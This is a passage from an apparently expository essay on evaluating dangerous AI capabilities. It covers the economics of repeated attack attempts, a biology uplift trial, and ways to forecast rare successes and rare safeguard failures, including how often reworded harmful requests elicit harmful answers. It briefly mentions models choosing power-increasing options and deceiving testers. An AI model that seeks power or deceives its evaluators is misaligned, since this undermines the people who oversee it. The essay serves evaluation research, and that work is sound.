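A low success rate is dangerous when the attacker can tell which attempt worked, attempts take little time or money, nobody notices or punishes the failures, and a failed attempt does not spoil the next one.

Recognising a success gets harder as successes get rarer. Suppose that a checker accepts every real success but also accepts a fraction f of the failures. The odds that an accepted attempt is real are then

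[p / (1 − p)] / f

If 1% of attempts succeed and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failures, about half of the accepted attempts are real successes. If only 0.01% of attempts succeed, about one in a hundred is. Making more attempts doesn't change these fractions. An attacker with a weak model therefore needs a much more accurate checker than an attacker with a strong model.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much more thorough set to decide which programs really worked. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be faulty if they came from weaker models. Some models were so unreliable that even unlimited retries would not have let them match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted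 points for accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even with free computing.

The same problem occurs in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic marking and marking by hand that persisted however many solutions a model produced. False successes were more common on harder problems. According to METR's note, Brown and colleagues found that common ways of choosing among attempts stopped improving after several hundred attempts when no automatic checker existed.

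The cost of an attempt includes more than the model's computing. METR argues that it should include everything spent, such as the cost of running an experiment that the model proposes. If each attempt costs $1 in computing and has a 1% chance of success, a success costs $100 on average. If a person also spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt, that rises to $5,100. An automatic checker would reduce that figure much more than a cheaper model would.

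Detection limits attackers in the same way as a poor checker. If each failure has a probability d of ending the whole attack, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the odds of succeeding before being stopped are

[p / (1 − p)] / d

If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack (d = 10%), the odds of success with unlimited attempts are ten times the odds with one, the same gain as one generation in the tenfold series. If d is 1%, the gain equals two generations. If every failure ends the attack, retrying doesn't help. On a graph of log-odds, the line stays straight with detection, which limits how far retries can shift it.

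The formula also covers undetected failures that prevent further attempts, for example by crashing the target system. In that case, d is the probability that a failure has this effect. Attackers can reduce this problem by moving to another target. Irregular therefore considers cost per success most informative for criminals who attack many systems and need to breach only a few. Government hackers pursuing one well-defended target may get very few attempts, so the success rate per attempt matters more for them.

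### Software attacks and laboratory work

Searching for flaws in software that anyone can download meets all four conditions well. The attacker can work on a private copy, restart it after each failure and run many attempts at once without the owner knowing. For some kinds of flaw, a program can check almost perfectly whether a find is real. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and report that all of them were real. Using a flaw against a live network is riskier because defenders may notice, but by then the attacker has made most of the failed attempts in private.

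Laboratory biology meets the conditions much less well. An attempt can take days or weeks and use up materials and bench time, and checking whether it worked may require a separate measurement. A beginner can also carry out a language model's good advice badly, so the relevant p is the success rate of a person with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble work with both beneficial and harmful uses. Of these participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.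 Everyone received four hours of training in using language models and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

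Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average. Including the time of those who did not finish, each of the nine completions took about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. By comparison, a success in the first of Irregular's cyber challenges cost $224. The 2,500-hour figure is rough because participants also worked on tasks outside the core sequence, but cheaper computing would do little to reduce it.

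Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant, and a higher proportion of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On one task, they succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They designed that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

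The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the observed rate without models was 6.6%. At that rate, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. They would have missed even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%, roughly a quarter of the time.

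For a harder task, the same design could barely detect the early growth in success rates that matters most for cost per success. If models raised a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, a group of 77 would still have a 46% chance of producing no successes. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and the newest became available only in the trial's final week. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for beginners, but it can't rule out that they made success twice as likely.

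## Measuring and forecasting successes too rare for an ordinary test

When a model fails every attempt in a test, its success rate per attempt (p) need not be zero, but the number of attempts limits how high it could plausibly be. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the usual 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success probability p is close to 3/n when n is large. The bound is 26% after ten failures, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000. Ten attempts are therefore a poor test for rare successes. They have a 10% chance of producing any success when p is 1%, and a 65% chance when p is 10%.

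If the 100 attempts are at 100 different tasks, the 3% limit applies roughly to the average p, not to the p of each task. A model that succeeded 60% of the time on three of the tasks and never on the others would still have a 6% chance of scoring zero.

Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, which can be expensive. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that one run on an AISI cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000 for recent leading models if it uses its full budget of 100 million tokens. At those prices, 299 runs would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million and still not distinguish a p of 0.5% from zero.

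### Sampling until something succeeds

Giving every task the same number of attempts means too many for the easy tasks and too few for the hard ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a method called PassUntil, in which a model keeps trying each task until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the r-th success comes on attempt K, the estimate of the success probability p is r/K.

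They trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tested them on writing short programs, working out dates and naming films from emojis. The smallest models had success rates as low as a few in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. As the models grew, p followed a Gompertz curve, in which −ln p falls as a power of size. For the first series, the fitted curve on the programming problems was

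p = e^(−3.54 × N^(−0.29))

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives a p of 0.006% at 30 million parameters, 0.35% at 200 million and 6.4% at 2.4 billion. The smallest model would need about 18,000 attempts per success, but its successes lie on the same curve as the largest model's.

Hu and colleagues then used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter models. Their best method fitted a separate curve to each problem.

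| Task | Model series | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | First | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming | Second | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Dates | Second | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Films from emojis | Second | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% figure, which is the closest of the four and probably partly luck. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the forecast. Still, predicting a score of a third of one percent to within a fifth of its value is impressive, because most tests could not detect a score that low.

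The estimate r/K is too high on average. If p is 1% and testing stops at the first success, it averages 4.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. Stopping at the second success lowers the average to 1.9%. The average is then about twice p whenever p is low, so the bias distorts the level more than the trend. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias. PassUntil also needs a reliable way to check answers, and it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing soon produces a success.

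Some abilities did not follow the Gompertz curve. On five of eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from a few examples, improvement sped up as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge.

Long chains of steps can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows its own Gompertz curve, the chain improves at a steady or slowing rate, because the fastest-improving steps soon stop mattering, leaving the slowest. They suggest that a model may have several ways of solving a task, and that a way that improves faster with size eventually overtakes the others. This fits their curves, but they call their test of it superficial.

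### Predicting GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI had already made a forecast of this kind over a much longer range. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's success on HumanEval, the same set of 164 programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast used the average of the logarithm of p across problems, and assumed that

−average(ln p) = αC^(−k)

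where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants.

Averaging logarithms makes progress on hard problems visible. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.01% of the time. If its success rate on the harder problem rises to 1%, the ordinary average rises only from 25% to 25.5%. The average of log₁₀ p rises by 1, as it would if p rose tenfold on a benchmark of equally difficult problems.

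But if a model never solves one of the problems, the average is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore needed problems that the small models could sometimes solve, and acknowledged that very low success rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate". It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The forecast shows that an ability already present at a low rate can grow predictably over a thousandfold increase in compute. It can't show the same for the 15 problems OpenAI left out, and a new dangerous ability would be more like those.

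### Scoring a known answer

Testers can measure much smaller probabilities without waiting for a success. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can feed it a correct answer and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. This takes one pass through the model and works even if that probability is one in a trillion.

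The result is the chance that the model produces that exact answer, so it is only a lower limit on p. A programmer can write the same program in thousands of ways, and the model may be more likely to produce one that the tester did not score. Hu and colleagues therefore measured how this probability related to p on problems with some successes, and applied that relationship to the problems with none.

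*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* compared forecasts based on the probability models assign to known solutions with forecasts based on compute, using the Pythia models and school mathematics problems. The formula based on known solutions was far more stable. Its constants hardly changed when the fit used only models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, whereas forecasts from compute were unreliable unless the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target. But the two methods were about equally accurate overall, and forecasting from known solutions also requires estimating what probability the future model will give them.

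### Newer forecasts, and how often they fail

Many benchmark scores don't follow a simple trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

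The 39% figure is a little harsh, because smooth S-curves are counted as failures on the grounds that they are hard to extrapolate. A more worrying finding for forecasters is that scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, even though the studies shared some training data. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. A trend that holds in one laboratory's tests may therefore not hold in another's.

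*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend the curves instead of choosing a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. That is a clear improvement for ordinary benchmarks, but percentage points are a poor measure of accuracy for rare successes. If p rose from 0.001% to 1% on a task, a forecast of zero would be off by only one point.

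The most promising recent method makes the test easier by a controlled amount. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, so that even small models scored above zero, and measured how the score changed with both the size of the hint and the scale of the model. In its simplest form, their formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help and the βs are constants. More help and more compute both raise the log-odds in a straight line, so each can stand in for the other. Small models with hints show how steep the lines are, and setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without hints. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling to the curve.

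In one series of models, scores on school mathematics problems stayed near zero up to 10²² training operations. When the models were shown a solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with more than 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Another kind of hint, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each token, gave the best forecast. That forecast used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, and it came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model trained with a thousand times as many. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low.

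Across all the series and benchmarks compared, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The worst ordinary forecast used the two smallest models of the Qwen2.5 family and predicted a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. With hints, the forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

One reason for caution is that the main comparison leaves out cases in which every model scored zero without hints, which are the cases where a false alarm would show up. Another is random variation in training. With the stronger model's help, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over several copies of most models, but 10.2 points when they used one copy of each.

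Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint for a longer task could replay part of a successful run and let the model finish it, though they have not tried this on safety tests. For a cyber range, a human expert could supply the successful run. Testers would have to choose the starting point carefully, because a hint that covers the one step a model can't do would let it score well even though its p without the hint was zero.

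### Could log-probabilities warn of dangerous abilities?

In 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda proposed using the probability a model assigns to known answers as an early warning. They pointed to seven BIG-bench tasks on which accuracy turned sharply upward at a certain model size, although the log-probability of the right answer had risen smoothly. If dangerous behaviour develops in the same way, a developer could track the log-probability of, say, a power-seeking response. It might rise for several generations before any model gave such a response in normal use, which would leave time to test remedies.

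Critics asked at which point on the smooth line anyone could have predicted that a jump was near. They also noted that Perez and Nanda had shown only tasks with a jump. If tasks without a jump have equally smooth lines, the line can't be used to predict one. Perez and Nanda then narrowed their claim, saying that the direction of the trend might indicate whether a behaviour will eventually appear, but not when.

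A defender of the proposal replied that the timing should depend on measurable things such as the length of the answer and how much a model's probabilities vary. The defender suggested testing this by predicting large models' scores from small models' data alone. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was close to such a test and mostly succeeded. But OpenAI measured how often the small models succeeded, which is much more informative than the log-probability of one answer.

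Another objection was that wrong answers gain probability too. Wei and colleagues had published an example in which the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and separated only after a little over 10²² training operations. If the right option's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, the model starts answering correctly if the strongest wrong option rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, but not if it rises to 2%.

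Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. The figure fell to 40% when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the available options, and it was lower still for accuracy. The Brier score, which had smoothed out jumps in earlier work, did not restore the correlation.

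A rising log-probability for a dangerous response may be a false alarm, because a better model gives more probability to coherent text of every kind, including a plan for a theft. A tester would have to compare the dangerous response with equally coherent harmless ones and see whether the gap in log-probability is closing.

The most serious problem is that many harmful tasks have no single correct answer to score. An intruder can break into a network with many different sequences of commands, each of which depends on how the network responds. A model could also deceive its testers in many ways. Testers could score the probability a model gives to the sequence one expert used, but that probability might fall as models got better, if they found routes the expert had missed.

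The wording of a test can also hide an ability that improves with scale. On a BIG-bench task called Web of Lies, Google's PaLM models scored about 50% at every size, which is no better than guessing. When researchers had them reason step by step, scores rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

The proposal works best for narrow questions with known answers, where it can show that a model is getting closer to the answer before the model gives it. It works much less well for the open-ended abilities that worried Perez and Nanda most.

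### From larger models to more queries

A developer also needs to know what a finished model will do when people use it far more than the testers did. If one query in a hundred million draws out a harmful response, a test of a million queries will probably find none, but ten billion queries from the public will draw out about a hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a small test.

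Their forecasts concern how often a model's safeguards fail, which is a matter of willingness more than ability. They start from the elicitation probability of each query, meaning the chance that one response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities and rises as p rises.
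3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. For example, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest of 1,000 scores.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expected this type because searching through more queries resembles training a model for longer, which lowers loss along a power law. This analogy is not a proof, so the evidence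 for the method has to come from its results.

The straight line means that −ln p for the worst query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. This is the Gompertz pattern again, with the number of different queries in place of model size. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues as follows.

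| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful response. But according to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that produces a harmful response about once in 15 tries.

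The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one harmful response when people send each query once. Like pass@k, that chance can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

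| Forecasts of the worst query | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

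The method is usually right to within a factor of ten, but its misses can be large enough to change a decision. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A third of the forecasts were underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of responses to every query would have taken too much computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a keyword. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 powers of ten on average. But the experiment left out substances for which one of the first 100 queries worked at least half the time, and a response that contains a keyword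 isn't necessarily useful.

The researchers also tested whether a model would choose a misaligned option, such as one that increased its power, when given different background instructions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned choice, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers need a forecast when no test instruction has pushed that probability above 50%, and for those cases the full paper reports larger errors of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

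*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure elicitation probabilities from real responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weights each response by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

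They also showed that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had drawn at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Those totals depend heavily on the program that judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than that, at least on that model's responses.

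### When people ask different questions

All of Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source and differ only in number. They say they did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have required generating that many.

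A test that includes only one version of each harmful request can badly misjudge the risk, because the wording can greatly change the elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round any safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it went from about one in eight million to 28%.

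Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so most original requests probably had versions in both groups. This makes the test much easier than predicting what new users will ask.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on users' real messages to a chatbot. They chose messages marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

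They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight beyond the test data. The forecast is too low if the highest scores climb faster than the line, and too high if they climb more slowly. The other assumption is that the test includes the kinds of query that turn out to be the worst.

A failure of this second assumption is harder to notice. Suppose that 0.32% of queries use a particularly effective trick, as in one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments. A test of 44 queries has an 87% chance of including none of them, while 891 queries in real use have a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and it may fit those perfectly without accounting for the trick.

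A better formula won't fix the forecast if a model's responses to common queries carry little information about its responses to rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the model so that its worst failures fell closer to the line used for the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But they trained on examples of the rare attacks, so a developer would have to know what those attacks look like. Neither the retraining nor the original forecast offers much protection against an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

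## Evidence that some jumps are in the model and not in the measurement

Most of the early-warning methods described so far work only if weak models show some trace of an ability, such as a rare success or a rising probability for the right answer. If no trace exists until some point in training, neither more attempts nor a finer score will give a warning before then. Several experiments suggest this can happen, though most used small models and all used harmless tasks.

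### A threshold in loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of school mathematics problems and two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. On these four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

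Results from all three models lay on the same curve, so loss predicted the scores whatever the model's size. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, some with 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. These models stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. A model of a given size may therefore have the ability or lack it, depending on how long its developer trained it.

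Exam questions have all-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues had shown can create a jump. Du and colleagues therefore rescored both sets of exam questions using the probability that each model gave to the right option. This also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same point. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but that improvement is misleading. With four options, a model that ignores the question and gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of

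(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Lower scores are better, and no model scored below 0.75 before the threshold. The models probably improved early on only because they became less confident in their wrong guesses.

The flat stretch remained under two continuous scores, which is strong evidence that scoring doesn't explain every case. But scores climb gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Du and colleagues also didn't rescore the mathematics problems, which require a whole chain of correct steps, so scoring may still explain the flat stretches there. And a loss of 2.2 doesn't mean the same thing for every model, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens.

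Berti and colleagues describe a related result from Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The thresholds appeared in the loss itself, which is continuous rather than pass-or-fail. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model with limited capacity does best to use it on whatever text reduces its total loss most, so a rare topic gets none until capacity is left over.

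A model's average loss doesn't always show which abilities it has. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities after the kind of data changed.

### The luck of a training run

Developers start training with random parameter values and usually present the text in random order. Most graphs of ability against scale show only one training run at each size, so they can't show how much these random choices affected the result.

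Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the chance of landing in the successful group and the average score both rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

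Suppose, as an invented example, that failing models score 0% and successful ones 80%, and that the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. Averaged over many runs, the scores are 8%, 24%, 40%, 56% and 72%, rising by 16 points at each step. Someone who trains only one model per size will see only zeros and 80s. There is a 57% chance that their graph shows a single leap and no drops, and the leap could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 41% chance that the score drops at least once from one size to the next. A leap would be real for those five models, but in a second set of five it could easily occur between different sizes.

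Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, so the groups didn't come from all-or-nothing scoring.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained each model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different random starts. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all copies of the smaller model scored about 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. When it made up 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When it made up more than 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger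 model reached that level in every run when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture.

The split persisted in the models' loss on the questions, although their loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster. But it mostly separates models that had learned how to answer a multiple-choice question from models that had not, and learning this is a much smaller achievement than knowing the answers. Du and colleagues' threshold on MMLU might have the same explanation, but they point out that scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start, and they attribute the difference to the tests' difficulty.

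Scores sometimes varied more among larger models. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each consistently applied one of the two rules.

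One change with size was abrupt even across many runs. In the addition experiment, none of the small models succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. At those sizes some runs succeeded, though most still failed. The minimum size for an ability can therefore be well below the size at which a typical run acquires it.

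If leading models also vary by chance between training runs, one of them could acquire a dangerous ability earlier than the average trend suggests, and a test of its predecessor might give no warning. Repeating the test many times would not help much, because that samples many answers from one trained model, while the chance variation is between training runs. We don't know how much leading models vary between runs, since nobody trains them hundreds of times.

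### Sudden changes inside small networks

A sudden gain is more convincing when someone can find what changed in the network. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability a model gave the correct digit stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved copies, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but every run with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

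The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads drew almost equally on all earlier digits. Afterwards, some focused on the preceding digit and others on the digit to copy, and the task needed both kinds of head.

To test whether this change caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from just after the jump. This alone recovered most of the improvement. This result is good evidence that the jump happened in the model, because the researchers measured a continuous probability, found the mechanism and reproduced most of the effect by changing it.

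The researchers studied the long wait before the jump using artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, a simple rule determined each cell in a row from its neighbours in the previous row. Models learned the rule easily when the rows were short. With 512 cells per row, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but they learned almost immediately once the researchers steered their attention towards the relevant cells. Nearly all the difficulty for these models was in learning which cells to attend to.

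Hong and Hong (2025) give a weaker example in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare one letter at a time, and found an early point in training at which its output changed from fragments to words. This change was not visible in the loss. But a word is correct only if every letter is right, so steady improvement on single letters could have produced much of the change.

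All these models are tiny. Even the largest Pythia model in the study had less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Models could also learn small skills suddenly while improving gradually overall. Baherwani and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that models learn many small skills abruptly but at different times, so the total loss falls smoothly.

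### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide large changes in scores on different groups of questions. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) looked at how 56 models answered multiple-choice questions, including the 14,042 in MMLU. They sorted the questions by how well the weaker models did on them. As training compute grew, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on the hardest fell and then rose.

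Invented figures show how these movements can offset each other.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Medium | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Very large | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The average doesn't move until both groups improve together, and then it rises steeply.

Scores on hard questions may fall at first because slightly better models are easier to mislead. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat does not flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² operations gave 29% to an option that would be right without the word "not", and 18% to the correct one. A model has to understand something about heat to make that mistake, so a score below chance can be a sign of progress. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to earlier findings that a network's errors can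 rise and then fall as it grows.

Weaker models may get some of the easy questions right only by luck. In Wu and Lo's example, the weaker models gave the four options 44%, 30%, 17% and 9% in the order listed, and the first happened to be right. A tendency to favour the first option would explain this as well as knowledge would. If such tendencies strengthen and then fade as models grow, scores on easy and hard questions could move in opposite directions without any change in real ability.

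When Wu and Lo used a continuous score similar to the Brier score, the rise on a set of Persian questions became smoother, but the steep rises on MMLU and arithmetic remained. This is further evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain the steep rises. But performance on the two groups of questions had been changing throughout the flat stretch, so the results don't imply that a new ability suddenly appeared.

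The pattern might make the rise predictable. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two forecasts. They report that this predicted the later rise well on three benchmarks. However, they located the threshold by eye on a graph that included the larger models' results, which a real forecaster would not have.

### Gradual rises across thousands of models

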